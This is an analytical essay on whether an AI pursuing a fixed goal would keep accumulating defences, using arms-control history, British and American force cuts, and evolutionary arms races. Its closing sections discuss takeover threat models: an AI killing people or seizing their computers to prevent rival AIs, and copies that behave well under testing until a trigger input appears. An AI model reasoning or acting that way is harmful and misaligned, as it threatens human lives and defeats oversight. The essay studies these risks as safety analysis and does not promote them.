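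In February 2026 New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired without a replacement. It had capped each country at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and required both to exchange data about their forces. The January counts predate its end, but the loss of the official data has already made later estimates harder. If governments also become less certain about each other's forces, they have more reason to plan for the worst case.

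Russia and the United States could quickly deploy more nuclear weapons because they already have warheads in storage. The Washington Times (2026) reported in June that Russia would mainly put more warheads on each missile, while the United States could also reactivate empty launchers. This may be harder for Russia than it sounds, because its modernisation programme faces long delays. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) found that the large increase in Russia's short-range nuclear weapons that the Pentagon predicted five years ago still hasn't happened.

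### What an AI would need

An AI could stop accumulating resources in the same way only if it could retaliate against attackers. The threat of retaliation doesn't stop hail, and it does little to deter anyone who can attack without being identified. It also has to be credible. McNamara insisted that a potential aggressor must believe in both America's ability to retaliate and its will to do so. Once the only red car is destroyed, an AI that cares about nothing else gains nothing by punishing whoever did it. It could make retaliation automatic, but then a false alarm might start a war nobody wanted. An AI with other cars left to protect would have more reason to carry out its threat.

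The rival must also have something to lose. Someone with only a mild preference for a blue car probably wouldn't repaint it if they would lose their house for doing so, so the red-car AI would need very little force to deter them. A rival AI that doesn't care about cities, people or its own survival may be much harder to threaten, though its plans might still depend on factories or computers that the red-car AI could destroy. A rival that expects to lose everything if it waits would also be hard to deter, as RAND's objection suggests, so the red-car AI might be safer if it looked less dangerous.

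Finally, some of the AI's means of retaliation have to survive an attack. If it could hide them using few resources, it might need only a few, whatever its rivals built. If rivals could find them, it would need more, as a state with vulnerable silos does. An AI with enough weapons would leave people the steel it no longer wanted, but it would not entirely reassure them, because its weapons might be enough to kill a fifth of them.

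Even a small yearly chance that deterrence fails adds up over time, so an AI with a long-lived goal might prefer to disarm its rivals, unless they also have forces that would survive its attack.

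## Did dominant powers disarm after their rivals collapsed?

A few states have lost their main rival, and their military spending afterwards is a rough test of whether the demand for security falls with the threat. The best-documented cases are the United States after the Soviet collapse in 1991 and Britain after its victories in 1815 and 1918.

Suppose a state wants m units of strength for each unit its strongest rival has, plus b units for everything else it does with its armed forces. If it responds only to rivals that exist, it wants

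x = m·y + b

where y is the strength of the strongest one. If it also prepares for rivals that could appear before it has time to rearm, it wants

x = m·max(y, z) + b

where z is the strength of the strongest rival it thinks could appear in that time.

Let m be 1 and b be 10. A state whose rival has 90 units wants 100. If the rival collapses and the next strongest has 20, the state should cut its forces to 30 if it cares only about existing rivals. If it fears a future rival with 60 units, it should stop at 70. But a state that needs 50 units for other purposes and faces a rival with 50 would also go from 100 to 70 if that rival collapsed and the next strongest had 20, even if it feared no future rival. To infer the motive, we therefore need to know what the remaining forces were for as well as the size of the cut.

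### The United States after 1991

| Year | Real military spending (1988 = 100) | Share of GDP | Active-duty troops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 100 | about 6% | 2.1 million |
| 1998 | about 70 | about 3% | 1.4 million |
| 2010 | about 130 | nearly 5% | 1.4 million |
| 2016 | about 100 | 3.4% | 1.3 million |
| 2025 | about 110 | 3.1% | 1.3 million |

The GDP shares for 2016 and 2025 come from SIPRI (2026), and the other figures are approximate. American military spending fell by about 30 per cent in ten years, after adjusting for inflation. Some of that fall came before the Soviet Union broke up, when Congress was already trying to reduce the budget deficit. Other countries cut back too. Conversable Economist's *Snapshots of Global Defense Spending* (2026) reproduces a SIPRI chart that shows a clear drop in world spending in the early 1990s.

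Western estimates from the late 1980s put Soviet military spending at roughly the American level. Ten years later no country came close to American spending, yet the United States was still spending more than two thirds of what it had spent in 1988, and it has not spent less since. The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq later pushed spending well above its 1988 level, although the number of troops hardly changed.

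In 2025 the United States spent $954 billion on its military, a third of the world total and more than the next six countries combined. Two of those six, Germany and Britain, are its allies. The United States spent 2.8 times as much as China and 1.8 times as much as China and Russia together. These comparisons use market exchange rates, which probably exaggerate the American lead because soldiers and many weapons cost less in China and Russia.

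### The plan to prevent a new rival

In February 1992 the Pentagon described the purpose of the remaining American forces in a secret draft of its Defense Planning Guidance, the document it uses to tell the armed services what to prepare for. According to the excerpts in MERIP's *One World, No Rivals* (1992), the "first objective" was to prevent a new rival from posing a threat on the scale of the Soviet one. The United States would therefore try to stop any hostile power from dominating a region with enough resources to support a global power. The draft listed Western Europe, East Asia, the former Soviet Union and Southwest Asia as such regions.

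This is a plan against z, a rival that did not yet exist. The National Security Archive's *Prevent the Reemergence of a New Rival* (2008), a collection of the declassified drafts, explains that Defense Secretary Dick Cheney and his advisers thought Cold War budgets were no longer possible and looked for cheaper ways to carry it out. They wanted to stay a generation ahead in weapons technology, keep some forces abroad, and preserve the ability to rebuild a larger military if a major threat appeared ("reconstitution"). They also hoped to look after the interests of Japan and Western Europe well enough that neither would feel a need to challenge American leadership.

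*The New York Times* published parts of the leaked draft on 8 March. Some analysts objected that its tone might encourage other powers to arm, the reaction that drives arms races in Richardson's model. Officials removed the phrase "new rival", but the journalist James Mann found most of the same ideas in later versions, in gentler language. *Choosing Primacy* (2018), a history of the episode, describes the draft as a blueprint for maintaining and extending American supremacy instead of retrenching.

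The plan shows that some officials feared future rivals, but its effect on budgets is less clear. Cheney published a revised version in January 1993, just before he left office, and real spending kept falling for several years.

Other plans focused on existing enemies. The Base Force plan of 1990 cut the armed forces by about a quarter. The Bottom-Up Review of 1993 called for forces that could win two regional wars at almost the same time, with Iraq and North Korea as the obvious opponents. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Quadrennial Defense Review 2010* (2010), planners in this period prepared for smaller versions of Cold War conflicts, modeled on the 1991 Gulf War.

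### Britain after 1815

Britain made much deeper cuts after the Napoleonic Wars, which left it with no serious rival at sea. Wilcox (2014), in *'These Peaceable Times are the Devil'*, found that the Royal Navy released 124,103 men between 1813 and 1817, and that its fleet shrank from 713 vessels in 1814 to 121 four years later. Barritt's review of the historian Evan Wilson's book *The Horrible Peace* instead gives 551 ships in commission in 1813 and 181 in December 1816. On either count, the number of working ships fell by at least two thirds in about four years.

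Britain could hardly have afforded not to cut its forces. The armed services took about 72 per cent of public spending in 1815, and the government had enormous debts. By 1823 the navy received only 9 per cent of the budget. In terms of the stopping rule, the opportunity cost of defence rose just as the danger fell, so we can't tell how much of the reduction came from each.

Wilson thinks Britain cut its forces so much that it couldn't impose its will on the world in the decade after 1815. In his account, Britain agreed with the United States to limit warships on the Great Lakes because it lacked money for ships, and ministers showed restraint elsewhere because they had few other choices. The number of men in the navy rose again after 1817, although no new rival had appeared, so the cuts may have left it with too few men for its peacetime duties.

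But the navy kept more of its battleships than these figures suggest. The website Weapons and Warfare lists 152 in 1810 and 112 in 1820, a reduction of only 26 per cent. This is a weak source for exact numbers, but Aspects of History's *Sea Power, Strategy, and Europe* similarly describes the government modernising the battle fleet and rebuilding the dockyards while cutting manpower. Many of the ships were in poor condition at first, and most had no crews, but they still gave Britain a head start over any country that had to build a fleet from nothing.

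Sailors were easier to replace than ships, but harder to replace than they had been in wartime. If Britain had resumed forcing men into the navy, it would have risked another war with the United States, which had gone to war in 1812 partly over that practice.

### The two-power standard

By 1889 Britain had several naval competitors again. On 7 March Lord George Hamilton, the minister in charge of the navy, told the House of Commons that the British fleet should be at least as strong as those of any two other countries combined. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, he attributed this standard to his predecessors. He said that Europe had previously had only one other considerable naval power, but now four or five countries were spending heavily on their navies. Meeting the same standard would therefore cost more.

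Hamilton thought the fleet's size should depend mainly on the force that others could use against British commerce, and only partly on how much commerce there was to protect. He acknowledged that Britain had friendly relations with every country, but he worried that a hostile faction might come to power in one of them and inherit a strong navy.

In a debate that May, a critic quoted figures for the tonnage of armoured ships, which Hansard also records:

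| Country | March 1887 | April 1890, expected |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 171,000 | 311,000 |
| France | 119,000 | 184,000 |
| Italy | 41,000 | 100,000 |
| Russia | 26,000 | 73,000 |
| Britain's tonnage divided by that of the next two | 1.07 | 1.10 |

Measured by tonnage, Britain already met the two-power standard and would still meet it before any of the new ships were ready. Hansard's *Naval Defence* records that the government still asked for £21.5 million to build more. Tonnage is a crude measure of strength, and Hamilton also wanted a reserve against surprise combinations of enemy fleets, but it is hard to see the programme as merely making up a shortfall.

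Hansard records that one member of Parliament predicted France would build more warships in response, perhaps in alliance with Russia, and asked, "where is such a policy likely to end?" According to Military Strategy Magazine, the British government hoped to discourage competitors, but France and Russia both raised their naval spending. Britain then added three battleships to the ten it had planned, and followed them with a programme for 12 more battleships and 20 cruisers.

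In December 1893 a speaker in the Commons said the country expected, as a "minimum standard of security", a navy equal to the next two European navies combined (Hansard). In the figures for 1890, France had 59 per cent of Britain's tonnage and Italy had 32 per cent, so Britain could still stay ahead of the two together, but not by much. If each of the next two powers had insisted on more than half of Britain's tonnage, no set of fleets could have satisfied all three countries.

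### The Ten Year Rule

In August 1919, after the First World War, Britain's War Cabinet told the armed services to plan on the assumption that the empire would not fight a great war for ten years. Army spending fell from £974 million in 1918–19 to £95 million in 1921–22, and to about £45 million the next year.

The Ten Year Rule caused little of this fall. An army that has just won a world war will shrink under almost any policy, and the historian John Ferris found that the rule had little effect on the services before 1924. The Treasury later used it mainly to control defence budgets. At the Washington Conference of 1921–22, Britain also gave up any claim to be stronger at sea than the next two powers, and accepted equality with the United States in battleships.

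In the second formula, the rule amounts to setting z at zero for ten years. The government still took some account of future danger. In 1924 the prime minister said that the original instruction also provided for expanding trained units in an emergency (Hansard (1924)). But in 1928 the government made the rule a standing assumption, so the ten years started again every day and the expected war never got any closer.

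The Cabinet abandoned the rule in March 1932, after Japan attacked Manchuria and Shanghai and the service chiefs complained of serious deficiencies. Rearmament started slowly. Engelsberg Ideas' *The fourth arm of defence* puts spending on the services at £113.9 million, or 2.8 per cent of GDP, in 1934–35 and £382.5 million, or 7.7 per cent, four years later. By 1936 officials were considering a new two-power standard for the navy, as Gibbs recounts in *Grand Strategy*, the official history of British rearmament.

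Britain's Ten Year Rule assumed that the country would not fight a great war for the next ten years. Although people often treat the rule as a foolish forecast, it was correct until September 1929, ten years before Britain entered the Second World War. The greater weakness was that the government kept the rule for more than two years after that and then took several more to rearm on a large scale. A state can safely keep small forces if it notices a new rival early enough and can rebuild them faster than the rival grows.

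### What were the remaining forces for?

Existing threats explain some of the forces the United States kept. Russia still had thousands of nuclear warheads, and Iraq and North Korea could still attack their neighbours. But Iraq and North Korea had tiny military budgets by American standards, so countering them probably did not require forces nearly as large as those of the 1990s.

New missions explain most of the later rise. The United States spent heavily in the 2000s because it was fighting in Afghanistan and Iraq, where it faced no great-power opponent. Britain's navy also took on new work after 1815, including coastguard duties, fishery patrols and intercepting slave ships off West Africa. Forces used for such purposes belong in b and are weak evidence about fear of future rivals.

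Commitments to allies and partners also explain some American military spending. SIPRI counts military aid as part of the donor's spending. It attributes most of the 7.5 per cent fall in American spending in 2025 to a sharp reduction in such aid, which in earlier years had gone largely to Ukraine. Some of America's apparent demand for security was therefore other countries' demand. But this explanation overlaps with the fear of rivals. If American protection persuades Japan and Germany not to build much larger forces, it also keeps them from becoming competitors, which was an aim of the 1992 draft.

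Institutions also have reasons to preserve themselves. In 1818 the navy kept about 5,200 unemployed officers on half pay because it had no proper retirement system. It still issued 85 new lieutenants' commissions in 1822, and the radical politician Joseph Hume complained that many promotions were political. He may have been right about some of them, but as Wilcox points out, a navy that stopped promoting people would soon have had only old officers.

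The American defence reviews suggest something similar. The ideas behind them changed substantially between the end of the Cold War and 2010, but the Congressional Research Service found that the 2010 review planned only minimal changes to the forces themselves. The think tank CSBA headed part of its report on twenty years of force planning "More Complexity Doesn't Equal More Change". If the stated reasons for having forces change while the forces stay much the same, those reasons may not be why the forces are kept. Cohen (2018), in *The History and Politics of Defense Reviews*, calls such reviews political documents as much as analytical ones.

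Fear of future rivals is the hardest motive to measure, because officials can use it to justify almost any budget. China is a partial test, since it has become the kind of competitor that the 1992 draft was meant to prevent. Between 2016 and 2025, Chinese military spending grew by 62 per cent in real terms and American spending by 11 per cent, so American spending fell from about 4.1 times China's to 2.8 times. To keep the earlier ratio, the United States would have had to spend about $1.4 trillion in 2025, or 4.5 per cent of GDP. It spent a larger share in 2010, so it could presumably have afforded this.

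The United States has not acted as if it must keep a fixed multiple of its nearest rival's strength, whatever the cost. It could still have feared future rivals in the 1990s and kept a margin that it later let China use up. On the whole, fear of future rivals seems to have influenced what dominant powers kept more than how much they spent. Britain kept battleships and dockyards, and American planners prioritized advanced weapons and the ability to expand their forces, all of which take a long time to replace.

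### Where the cuts stopped

Britain cut its forces from wartime peaks after 1815 and 1918, while the United States cut from the level of a long peacetime rivalry. Britain predictably cut much more, removing two thirds or more of its working ships after 1815 and cutting army spending by about 95 per cent after 1918. America's 30 per cent cut is probably the better guide to what happens when a rival disappears without a world war.

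Britain and the United States both cut their forces, but neither disarmed completely. Britain after 1815 and the United States in the 1990s stopped cutting while they were still well ahead of any single rival in naval strength or military spending. In the 1920s Britain settled for less and accepted another power as its equal at sea, where strength mattered most to it.

The sample is only three cases from two countries, all included because the state ended up dominant. It therefore leaves out any power that lost its position by disarming too early or ruined itself by spending too much. Both countries also had other uses for the money, and Britain had large war debts. The red-car AI has neither, so it might keep all its defences even after its last rival is gone.

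## Do arms races in nature settle down?

The record of dominant powers has only three cases, and the dominant state survived in all of them. Plants, animals and microbes have competed for far longer, and the fossil record also includes lineages that died out. If a lineage becomes safer by improving its defences over a long time, old groups of species should die out less often than young ones.

### The Red Queen

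Leigh Van Valen, a biologist at the University of Chicago, tested this in his 1973 paper "A New Evolutionary Law". According to Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution*, he compared how long 25,000 groups of organisms had lasted and argued that extinction rates had stayed constant over very long periods, so a group's risk of dying out didn't fall as it aged. If 5 per cent of the genera in a family die out every million years, a genus has a 60 per cent chance of lasting another ten million, whether it is new or already fifty million years old. Under Lindy's law, by contrast, the older genus would be much safer.

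Van Valen's explanation was that much of a species' environment consists of other species, which are improving too. Oxfordstrat's *Leigh Van Valen* quotes him as saying that each species is, to a good approximation, "part of a zero-sum game against other species". When one gains, others lose ground and have to adapt, so on average species don't become safer. He called this the Red Queen's hypothesis, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can just to stay in place.

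His explanation is less certain than the pattern. Extinction rates would also be constant if most species died out in accidents, such as a change of climate, that were equally likely to kill old and new species.

Evolutionary geneticists later took up the idea of constantly shifting fitness to explain why sex evolved, as the blogger rpg points out in *The Original Red Queen's Hypothesis* (2010). Others now use "Red Queen" for any evolution between enemies that never comes to rest. Either meaning is discouraging for an agent that wants security, because Van Valen's species keep adapting without becoming any safer, and in the later sense they also can never stop.

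### Life and dinner

Richard Dawkins and John Krebs applied the idea of an arms race to particular enemies in *Arms races between and within species* (1979). They wrote that when predators improve, prey come under pressure to improve too, and a runaway escalation may follow. In *Evolutionary arms races and life*, Wadhawan (2013) quotes a passage on why enemies matter more than weather. A change in the climate is as likely to reverse as to continue, but an enemy that adapts keeps applying pressure in the same direction.

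Dawkins and Krebs thought evolutionary arms races could end with one side winning, with both sides reaching an equilibrium, or with a return to an earlier state. The winner may be the side with more at stake. A rabbit that loses a chase dies and leaves no more offspring, while a fox that loses one misses only its dinner and may still breed. They called this the life–dinner principle and expected it to put prey ahead.

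McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, put the principle into mathematics. In one of their models, running speeds vary around each species' average with a standard deviation of 1, and the faster animal wins. Foxes catch rabbits half the time if the averages are equal, and 92 per cent of the time if foxes are 2 units ahead. An extra unit of average speed, on either side, changes the chance of capture at a rate of

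(1/(2√π))·e^(−d²/4)

where d is the gap between the averages. At equal speeds this is 0.28, whether both animals are slow or both are fast.

Each unit of protection against hail removes less danger than the last, but in a race between equal rivals who improve together, each unit is worth as much as the one before. If every unit has the same drawback, and that drawback is small enough for the race to start, it will never stop the race. The race can stop only if each further unit has a bigger drawback than the one before, much as fatigue has to outweigh reaction in Richardson's model.

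McLean and colleagues left costs out. Suppose we add one, so that the next unit of speed costs an animal some multiple of its present speed, and each species settles where this cost equals the benefit:

| Value of winning, rabbit / fox | Cost multiple | Rabbit's speed | Fox's speed | Chance of capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 1 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 50% |
| 1 / 1 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 50% |
| 2 / 1 | 0.2 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 23% |

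If both animals give up half as much for the same speed, they become twice as fast, but the rabbit is no safer. Doubling what the rabbit has at stake gives the result Dawkins and Krebs expected.

But selection also depends on how often the two species meet, and most rabbits rarely meet a fox. Dawkins later proposed a "rare-enemy principle", that abundant prey will evolve little in response to rare predators. McLean and colleagues' other model combines the two principles. In it, the strength of selection on each species equals the share of its deaths caused by losing these encounters, divided by the predator's success rate. Rabbits that lose are caught, and foxes that lose too often starve.

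Suppose each fox kills 50 rabbits a year and there are 500 rabbits per fox. Foxes then kill rabbits at a rate of 0.1 per rabbit per year. If other causes kill them at a rate of 0.9, foxes account for 10 per cent of rabbit deaths. If starvation accounts for 20 per cent of fox deaths, selection is twice as strong on foxes as on rabbits, even though a fox that fails to catch a rabbit loses only a meal. With 100 rabbits per fox, foxes account for 36 per cent of rabbit deaths, and selection is stronger on the rabbits.

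In the running-speed model, the gap between the species often settles while both keep getting faster. Once one side is far ahead, selection weakens on both. If the foxes are ahead, for example, a slightly faster rabbit still gets caught and a slightly faster fox gains almost nothing. At a gap of 4 units, extra speed helps about one fifty-fifth as much as it does at equal speeds. Because the success rate can hold steady while both species get faster, an observer who saw only how safe the rabbits were might think the race had ended.

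### Equilibrium, extinction and cycles

Most traits can't grow without limit. Dieckmann, Law and Marrow (1995), in *Evolutionary cycling in predator-prey interactions*, modelled a race over a trait such as body size, where bigger isn't always better. Prey have a best size when no predators are about, and predators do best against prey of a size that suits their own. With N prey and P predators, the numbers change as

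dN/dt = N·(r − αN − βP)

dP/dt = P·(eβN − m)

Here r is the prey's birth rate, α measures how much the prey crowd one another, β is the rate at which a predator kills them, and m is the predators' death rate. The harvesting efficiency, e, is the number of new predators produced per kill. Because α depends on the prey's size and β on the sizes of both prey and predator, a mutant of a slightly different size may do better than its relatives and replace them.

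Without predators, the prey population settles at r/α. Predators can survive only if eβr/α is greater than m. In some versions of the model, selection drives the prey towards sizes at which this condition fails. The predators die out, and the prey then evolve towards the size that is best for them without predators.

If the predators survive, what happens depends mainly on their efficiency and on how fast the prey evolve compared with them. Dieckmann (1997), in *The Dynamical Theory of Coevolution*, which reprints the paper, sets out the conditions:

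| Harvesting efficiency | Prey evolve fast enough | Prey evolve too slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Predators can't survive | Predators can't survive |
| Low | Sizes settle | Sizes settle |
| Intermediate | Sizes cycle without end | Sizes settle |
| High | Sizes settle at one of two points | Sizes settle at one of two points |

Predator and prey sizes cycle only if predators are efficient enough to push prey away from their best size, but not so efficient that they don't need to follow the prey's changes. The prey must also evolve fast enough to keep predators from catching up. When predators are highly efficient, the sizes settle at values that depend on where they started. The cycles persisted when the model included random mutations and variation within each species, though large mutations could obscure them.

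Some biologists had argued that this kind of evolution could continue forever only if a trait could increase forever. The cycles disprove that, since sizes keep changing within fixed limits. An agent in a similar contest might have to keep changing its defences without needing ever more material.

*Effects of rapid prey evolution on predator-prey cycles* describes a related pattern in laboratory cultures of algae and rotifers, tiny animals that eat algae. Edible and inedible algae take turns being common, sometimes while the total amount of algae hardly changes. But both types are present throughout, whereas in Dieckmann and colleagues' model new mutants keep replacing old types.

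Later models added less orderly outcomes. Dercole et al. (2003), in *Bifurcation analysis of a prey predator coevolution*, list chaotic evolution and "evolutionary suicide", in which a population evolves a trait that causes its own extinction. Zu, Wang and Huang (2016), in *Evolutionary Diversification of Prey and Predator Species Facilitated by Asymmetric Interactions*, gave attack and defence explicit costs and found five outcomes, which depended partly on how those costs rise, so costs don't guarantee a single resting point.

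### Snakes that outran their prey

Newts of the genus *Taricha*, in western North America, carry tetrodotoxin, a poison that blocks nerve and muscle signals. Some have up to 14 milligrams, enough to kill 10 to 20 people. In many places, common garter snakes have evolved resistance to the poison and eat the newts.

In *Phenotypic Mismatches Reveal Escape from Arms-Race Coevolution*, Hanifin, Brodie and Brodie (2008) compared newts and the snakes that eat them at 28 sites along more than 2,000 kilometres, from British Columbia to southern California. They measured the poison in 383 newts and used earlier tests of how fast 2,449 snakes could crawl after being injected with it. From these they estimated how eating a local newt would affect an average local snake's speed. They counted the snakes as clearly ahead where every newt would leave the snake with more than 85 per cent of its normal speed,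 and the newts as clearly ahead where every newt would leave it with less than 15 per cent.

The snakes were clearly ahead at ten sites, and the newts at none. At six of the ten, the newts had little or no poison and the snakes had only the slight resistance of their ancestors, so the race had probably never started. At the other four, the newts were moderately to highly poisonous and the snakes were among the most resistant known. Hanifin and colleagues concluded that both had escalated there until the snakes escaped the race.

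One mutation may be enough for such an escape. At Willow Creek in California, the snakes' extreme resistance comes from a change to a single building block (amino acid) of the protein that the poison attacks. These snakes can still eat a slightly more poisonous newt, so selection no longer favours more poison. The snakes are protected at least until a much more poisonous kind of newt appears.

This result goes against the life–dinner principle, since the newts are the ones whose lives are at stake. But the snakes face an unusual danger for predators, because eating the wrong newt can kill them. Other researchers have suggested that newts fall behind because they depend on limited ingredients from their surroundings to make the poison. Hanifin and colleagues point out, however, that some newt populations do reach extreme levels of poison.

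The history is partly guesswork, because the study shows each site at only one time and sampled as few as two newts at some of them. The six quiet sites might once have had an arms race that later reversed. Resistance slows the snakes down, so we might expect them to lose it once they no longer need it. But Hanifin and colleagues found no mismatched sites at an intermediate level, where a reversal would show. A later study, *The geographic mosaic of arms race coevolution*, found that newt poison rose and fell with snake resistance along another series of sites. According to its full title, the pattern closely matches the structure of the newt populations, so some of the differences between sites may reflect which newts breed with one another.

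### From escalation to fluctuation

Bacteria and phages, the viruses that infect them, evolve so fast that researchers can watch an arms race from its beginning. In early experiments, mostly on *E. coli*, the race soon ended because bacteria evolved that the phages could not infect. The review *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes* reports that these races lasted between half a cycle and one and a half cycles, where a cycle consists of new resistance followed by a phage that overcomes it.

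The bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and one of its phages keep escalating for longer. In *Host-parasite coevolutionary arms races give way to fluctuating selection* (2011), Hall, Scanlan and colleagues tracked resistance and infectivity as the two evolved together, along with changes in a phage gene involved in infection. Shorter studies of this pair had found an arms race, in which the bacteria evolved to resist more phages and the phages evolved to infect more bacteria. Hall and colleagues found that this escalation slowed over a longer period.

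Selection still favoured different types at different times, however, and these fluctuations became more important as the escalation weakened. Hall and colleagues attribute this to the disadvantage of being a generalist. Bacteria that resist many phages tend to grow more slowly, so they eventually do better by losing resistance to phages that have become rare. Because other species face such disadvantages too, Hall and colleagues suggest that arms races may generally end this way.

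Researchers tell the two patterns apart by exposing bacteria to phages from different dates. In an arms race, today's phages can still infect last year's bacteria, whereas under fluctuating selection they infect recent bacteria best and older ones less well. *Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales* describes a test of this kind with microbes from horse chestnut leaves. The phages infected bacteria from the recent past best and those from four months earlier less well, which suggests that fluctuating selection also occurs outside the laboratory.

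Whether an arms race settles down depends on resources and on how much populations mix, though. Lopez Pascua, Hall and colleagues, in *Higher resources decrease fluctuating selection during host–parasite coevolution*, found that extra nutrients moved populations away from fluctuation. One likely reason, noted in *Rapidly fluctuating environments constrain coevolutionary arms races by impeding selective sweeps*, is that resistance reduces fitness less where food is plentiful. In soil, Gómez, Ashby and Buckling (2015), in *Population mixing promotes arms race host–parasite coevolution*, turned fluctuation back into an arms race by mixing the populations, which probably exposed the bacteria to more phages. Similarly, an agent that stops building defences because they use too many resources could start again when it gains resources or meets more rivals.

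Some doubt that these are arms races at all. *What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?* points out that in many experiments the bacteria end up about as numerous as bacteria kept without phages, while a few phages persist, which could happen with little coevolution. An arms race may also end because the burden of escalating destroys one side. *Phage therapy for Klebsiella pneumoniae* (2025) predicts that sustained escalation will drive either the bacteria or the phages to extinction.

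### Why trees stop growing

A tree in a forest needs to be about as tall as its neighbours to get light. If every tree were half as tall, the forest as a whole would receive the same sunlight, and the trees could put the energy they saved on wood into seeds. But a tree that grew a little taller than the rest would shade them and leave more offspring, so over generations the forest would grow taller again.

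If a trunk keeps its proportions, doubling its height takes eight times as much wood. A tree also has to pull water up from its roots to its leaves. At 100 metres, just supporting the column of water takes a pull of nearly ten atmospheres, and friction adds to that. The tallest known trees, coast redwoods in California, reach about 116 metres.

Most forests stop growing taller well below that, at the height where another metre would reduce a tree's growth and seed production more than the extra light would increase them. The trees still compete at this height, and each would benefit from another metre if it could add one without those losses.

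### Enemies that can plan

An AI that hoards steel faces physical limits too, and will stop when it can't get any more. Trade-offs are a less dependable limit. A tree or a bacterium uses resources for defence that it could have used to reproduce, so any variety that puts too much into defence leaves fewer descendants. The red-car AI faces no such trade-off when it adds another ton of steel, so it would keep building past the point where a tree would stop, unless it had other goals or feared its rivals' reaction.

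Evolution also has no foresight. The newts at Willow Creek can't evolve a much stronger poison step by step, because the intermediate steps would burden the newts without saving any. A rival AI that fell equally far behind could design a much stronger weapon and build it in one go, so an equally large lead over it might not be safe.

Foresight also lets an agent prepare for enemies that are rare or have yet to appear. A rabbit population hardly adapts to a predator that kills few rabbits, and can't adapt at all to one that hasn't arrived. A planning agent might put far more resources into defence than any animal does, because it can imagine more enemies than it will ever meet.

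But planning also offers a way out that trees don't have. Two agents that foresee where an arms race leads could agree not to build up, provided each can detect a violation by the other before falling behind.

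## Can an agent be secure against rivals that do not yet exist?

An agent can't make an agreement of that kind with a rival that does not yet exist, and nobody can count that rival's weapons. An agent that wants to be safe from a future rival can only guess how strong the rival will be, so the amount of defence it wants depends mainly on how likely it thinks very strong rivals are.

### The shape of the guess

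Suppose one rival will eventually attack, and the agent keeps what it has if its strength, x, is at least as great as the rival's strength, Y. We can choose the unit of strength so that the agent sees an even chance of the rival having less than one unit. That still leaves a great deal open. The agent might believe that

P(Y > x) = 2^(−x)

in which case each further unit halves the chance that the rival is too strong. Or it might believe that

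P(Y > x) = 1/(1 + x)

which statisticians call a heavy-tailed belief, because very large values remain fairly likely.

| Risk of defeat the agent will accept | Strength needed, exponential belief | Strength needed, heavy-tailed belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 3.3 | 9 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 999 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 20 | 999,999 |

The two formulas have the same shapes as the fast and slow curves for defences, so when strength takes few resources to build, an agent that again weighs the risk against the resources it uses stops building much sooner under the exponential formula. But those curves described how well defences work, which an agent can test, and it can't test a rival that nobody has built.

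A small doubt about the exponential belief can greatly increase the number of units an agent needs. Suppose the agent assigns 99 per cent probability to the exponential belief and 1 per cent to the heavy-tailed one. To reduce its risk to one in a million, it needs 9,999 units instead of 20, because almost all the remaining risk comes from the belief it considers unlikely. Experience removes this doubt slowly. If the agent meets ten rivals and none has more than 5 units, the probability it assigns to the heavy-tailed belief falls to about 0.2 per cent, but it still needs more than 2,200 units.

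### People who could build another one

The AI can at least guess where a rival would come from. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares argued that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another if nobody stopped them. They might have no chance against the existing AI, but the next one they built could be a problem for it. Soares thought the AI would probably find it easier to destroy humanity than to protect all its infrastructure against whatever people built next, or to monitor people who were trying to evade it.

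The argument applies even if the AI wants nothing that people have. The If Anyone Builds It supplement adds that people could finish a competing system at any time, which might push a young AI into acting before it is ready.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied to Soares that this threat would hardly matter to a very powerful AI. He guessed that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to keep the chance of serious trouble from humanity much lower than one in a billion. Another commenter thought that running several superintelligent police officers for every human would take little energy compared with what the human's own body uses.

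If Christiano is right, an AI would spare people as long as it gave their survival more than about a billionth of its care. An AI that didn't value their survival at all would still have a slight reason to kill them. Christiano therefore thought the real disagreement was over whether an AI would care even a tiny amount about people. Soares answered that his post was only about an AI that didn't.

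Christiano's numbers are guesses about an AI that has already won. He thought a weaker AI might find that killing most people was the easiest way to win, and that AIs at war with each other might seize resources from people to gain a few days. The danger that people will build a rival is also greatest early on, while they still own most of the chips and factories.

### Successors and copies

An AI can also create its own rivals. If it designs a more capable version of itself, it has to make sure the new version still wants the car red, and it may be better at building minds than at checking what they want.

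Copies can change after the AI has made them. In *AGI and Lock-in*, a study of how long an AI-run institution could last, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) suggest that an AI might store its values as a mixture of habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, as humans seem to. Those values could then shift as the AI learns about the world. Most goals also depend on other concepts, whose meanings may change. For example, if the goal is to keep something painted red, a copy that comes to count burgundy as red could end up protecting burgundy paint.

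Copies of a selfish mind could be in conflict from the start, because each would want its own happiness. The red-car AI avoids this problem because all its copies want the same thing for the same car. But each additional copy adds to the risk that one will turn into a rival. If every copy independently has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so each year, a million copies have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one rival that year.

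Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that the AI could often reset its copies to a state it has tested, have copies that have learned little supervise those that have learned more, and put important decisions to a majority vote. A vote helps when copies drift in random directions, but not when the same argument changes them all. A very cautious institution could keep its AIs away from such arguments, or even stop all progress in philosophy.

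Testing has limits too, because a disloyal copy could behave well until it saw an input the testers couldn't produce, such as the factors of an extremely large number. The AI would then have to supervise the copy whenever such an input appeared, or be able to read the copy's intentions directly.

### Outgrow, prevent or detect

An agent could try to become stronger than any rival that might ever appear. If it holds the heavy-tailed belief, this takes the enormous amounts in the table. It may also be impossible because, as the If Anyone Builds It supplement notes, some attacks could always take a lot of resources to defend against.

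An agent that prevents rivals from arising doesn't need to estimate how strong they would be. The Pentagon's 1992 draft guidance aimed to prevent new rivals, partly by reassuring allies. A superintelligence might instead confiscate the computers that people could use to build a competitor, or kill those people.

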